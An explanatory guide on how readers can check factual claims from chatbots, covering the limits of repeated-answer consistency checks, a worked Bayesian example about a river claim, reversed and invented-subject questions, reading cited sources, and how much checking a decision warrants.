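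*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, Pranav A and colleagues, 2026) asked four small models each question three times. When asked who composed *The Mission*, one model answered "various", "James Horner" and "The Doors". The composer was Ennio Morricone, but the disagreement between the answers would have warned a reader. Masahito Noto plays football, but when asked for his sport, the model answered "baseball" all three times, which would have given a reader no such warning.

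Such repetition was common in three of the four models. When none of the three answers to a PopQA question was right, at least two of them matched in 59% to 65% of cases for those models, but in 16% for the fourth. The value of this check therefore depends heavily on the model.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, used a stricter definition, counting an error as self-consistent only if 15 further answers all had the same meaning as the first. As models grew, these errors remained about as common or increased slightly, while other errors became much rarer. Semantic entropy separated the other errors from correct answers well, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, about as good as guessing or worse.

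Rewording the question can expose some guesses, but it can miss errors that persist across prompts. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) distinguishes these persistent errors from random ones, which tend to change with the prompt. Persistent errors can come from misconceptions or partial knowledge in the training data. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) likewise concludes that consistency checks miss "stubborn" errors, which recur across repeated samples.

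Asking a different model is a better way to catch these errors. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Two models can still share a misconception, or find the same faulty page if both search the web.

### What are three matching answers worth?

Suppose that GPT-5 says Island Brook joins the Pequonnock in Monroe. Its measured precision on obscure rivers was about 50%, so that can serve as the prior, meaning the chance that the claim is true before any checking. The reader asks where Island Brook joins the river in three new sessions, and each answer is "Monroe". Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

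odds after = odds before × (chance of three matches if the claim is true ÷ chance of three matches if it is false)

The next two values are assumptions, not measurements:

- If the claim is true, each new answer has a 90% chance of naming Monroe. The chance of three matches is 0.9³, or 0.729.
- If the claim is false, each new answer has a 30% chance of naming Monroe anyway. The chance of three matches is 0.3³, or 0.027.

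Before checking, the odds that the claim is true are 1 to 1. Dividing 0.729 by 0.027 gives 27, so the odds after checking are 27 to 1, or a 96% chance that it is true.

That result depends on the false answers being independent. Some false claims are more like the one about Masahito Noto, which the model repeated every time. Let s be the share of false claims that the model repeats as reliably as true ones:

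chance of three matches if the claim is false = s × 0.729 + (1 − s) × 0.027

| Share of false claims reliably repeated (s) | Chance of three matches if false | Chance the claim is true after three matches | Highest chance after any number of matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.027 | 96% | almost 100% |
| 20% | 0.167 | 81% | 83% |
| 50% | 0.378 | 66% | 67% |
| 100% | 0.729 | 50% | 50% |

If the model reliably repeats a fifth of its false claims, three matching answers raise the chance that a claim is true from 50% to 81%, and asking a hundred times could raise it only to 83%. After a few matches, almost all of the remaining risk comes from errors that the model will keep repeating.

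Darshan and colleagues' figures suggest that assuming independence would make a reader far too confident. They don't give a value for s, because they count cases in which two of the three answers matched as well as those in which all three did, and because they come from much smaller models than GPT-5.

A different answer can be more informative than a matching one. If s is 50%, three matches raise the chance from 50% to 66%, but one or more mismatches lower it to 30%.

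Asking a second model provides more evidence than asking the first one again. Suppose the second model also gives the answer "Monroe", and that it had a 60% chance of doing so if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The 60% is another assumption, and the 10% is roughly Tan and colleagues' 9.6%. The odds that the claim is true then rise by a factor of six. If s is 20%, the probability that it is true rises from 81% to 96%.

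The prior is uncertain too. Wikipedia omits many true details, so the real precision may be higher than 50%. With a prior of 70% and s at 20%, three matches would give the claim a 91% chance of being true. The claim is false, because Island Brook joins the river in Bridgeport. A reader can settle the question by checking the local watershed plan, but not by collecting more repeated answers.

### Reversed questions and invented neighbours

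A reader can also reverse the question. If a model says that Bobby Paterson formed Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again, the reader can start a new session and ask which band he formed with three former members of Friends Again. A model that has learned the connection well should often answer correctly in both directions, but if it was guessing, its second answer may not match the first.

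A model's failure to answer the reversed question is weak evidence that its original claim was wrong, because models often recall a fact in only one direction. Reasoning nearly closed this gap for GPT-5, so the check makes more sense with reasoning switched on. How much a correct reversed answer supports the claim depends on how often false claims pass the same test, which Calderon and colleagues' results don't show.

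The check works only when the reversed question has one clear answer. Asking which river is 17 miles long would be useless, because many are.

A reader can also ask the model about something similar to the subject that doesn't exist, such as a made-up tributary of the Pequonnock River. The reader should first search for the name to check that no real stream has it. If the model describes the stream's course and history, its equally fluent description of the real river deserves less trust.

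Models differed greatly in how they responded to subjects that Giordano and Razniewski had invented, even with instructions to return nothing for unknown subjects. A chatbot without such instructions might make up more information.

Passing the test is much less informative than failing it, because models may make more errors about half-familiar subjects than about invented ones. A model could correctly reject the made-up tributary and then give the wrong length for the Pequonnock. The test is therefore better for identifying a model that often makes things up than for confirming that a particular explanation is accurate.

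### Opening the cited sources

A source can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the model's memory. In Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment, adding three links to an answer without an explanation reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68% and raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 73%. The links were much less effective when the answer also had an explanation, as most chatbot answers do. When the model was wrong, people who saw both links and an explanation were right 23% of the time, compared with 22% for people who saw neither.

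One reason is that most participants, 189 of 308, never clicked on a link. When the model was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. When the model was right, the figures were 82% and 75%. People who clicked also spent about a minute longer on the question.

Participants decided for themselves whether to click, so some of the difference may be due to more careful people opening more links. Even those who clicked usually got the question wrong when the model did, although the sources were relevant and tended to be accurate. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Some participants may also have opened a page without finding the passage they needed.

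A reader should look in the cited source for the sentence that supports the exact claim, including its date, units and conditions. Even models with web search can cite real sources that don't support their claims.

This check fails when the source is wrong. The encyclopedia article that gives the Pequonnock's drainage basin as 0.125 square miles would appear to confirm an explanation that made the same mistake. A second, independent source could reveal the error.

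### How much checking is enough?

The answer depends on what would happen if the claim were wrong. A check is worth making if:

(1 − p) × d × harm > cost of checking

Here p is the chance that the claim is right and d is the chance that the check would catch an error. Suppose opening and reading a source takes five minutes and catches 80% of errors. The table shows the minimum time a mistake would have to waste to justify the check.

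| Chance the claim is right | Check if a mistake would cost more than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 13 minutes |
| 80% | 31 minutes |
| 95% | about 2 hours |
| 99% | about 10 hours |

A wrong length does little harm to someone who is merely curious about a river. That reader only needs to notice how obscure the river is, look for contradictions and avoid repeating precise figures as fact. Someone planning a day's walk along the river should check the access points and distances, because a mistake could waste hours, but doesn't need to check the river's history before going.

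Anyone who plans to publish an explanation should check every detail they repeat, since readers may copy any mistakes. They should also check any stated cause, because a search for names and dates can miss errors in it.

When health, legal rights or a large sum of money is at stake, even a 1% chance of error may justify a lot of checking. The risk also grows with the number of claims. If a decision depends on five independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only 77%. Each claim needs support from a current, authoritative source or a qualified person, not just agreement between chatbots. For example, someone buying a house beside the Pequonnock River could use a model to learn what a floodplain is, but should rely on the official flood map and a professional survey to decide whether the house is at risk.
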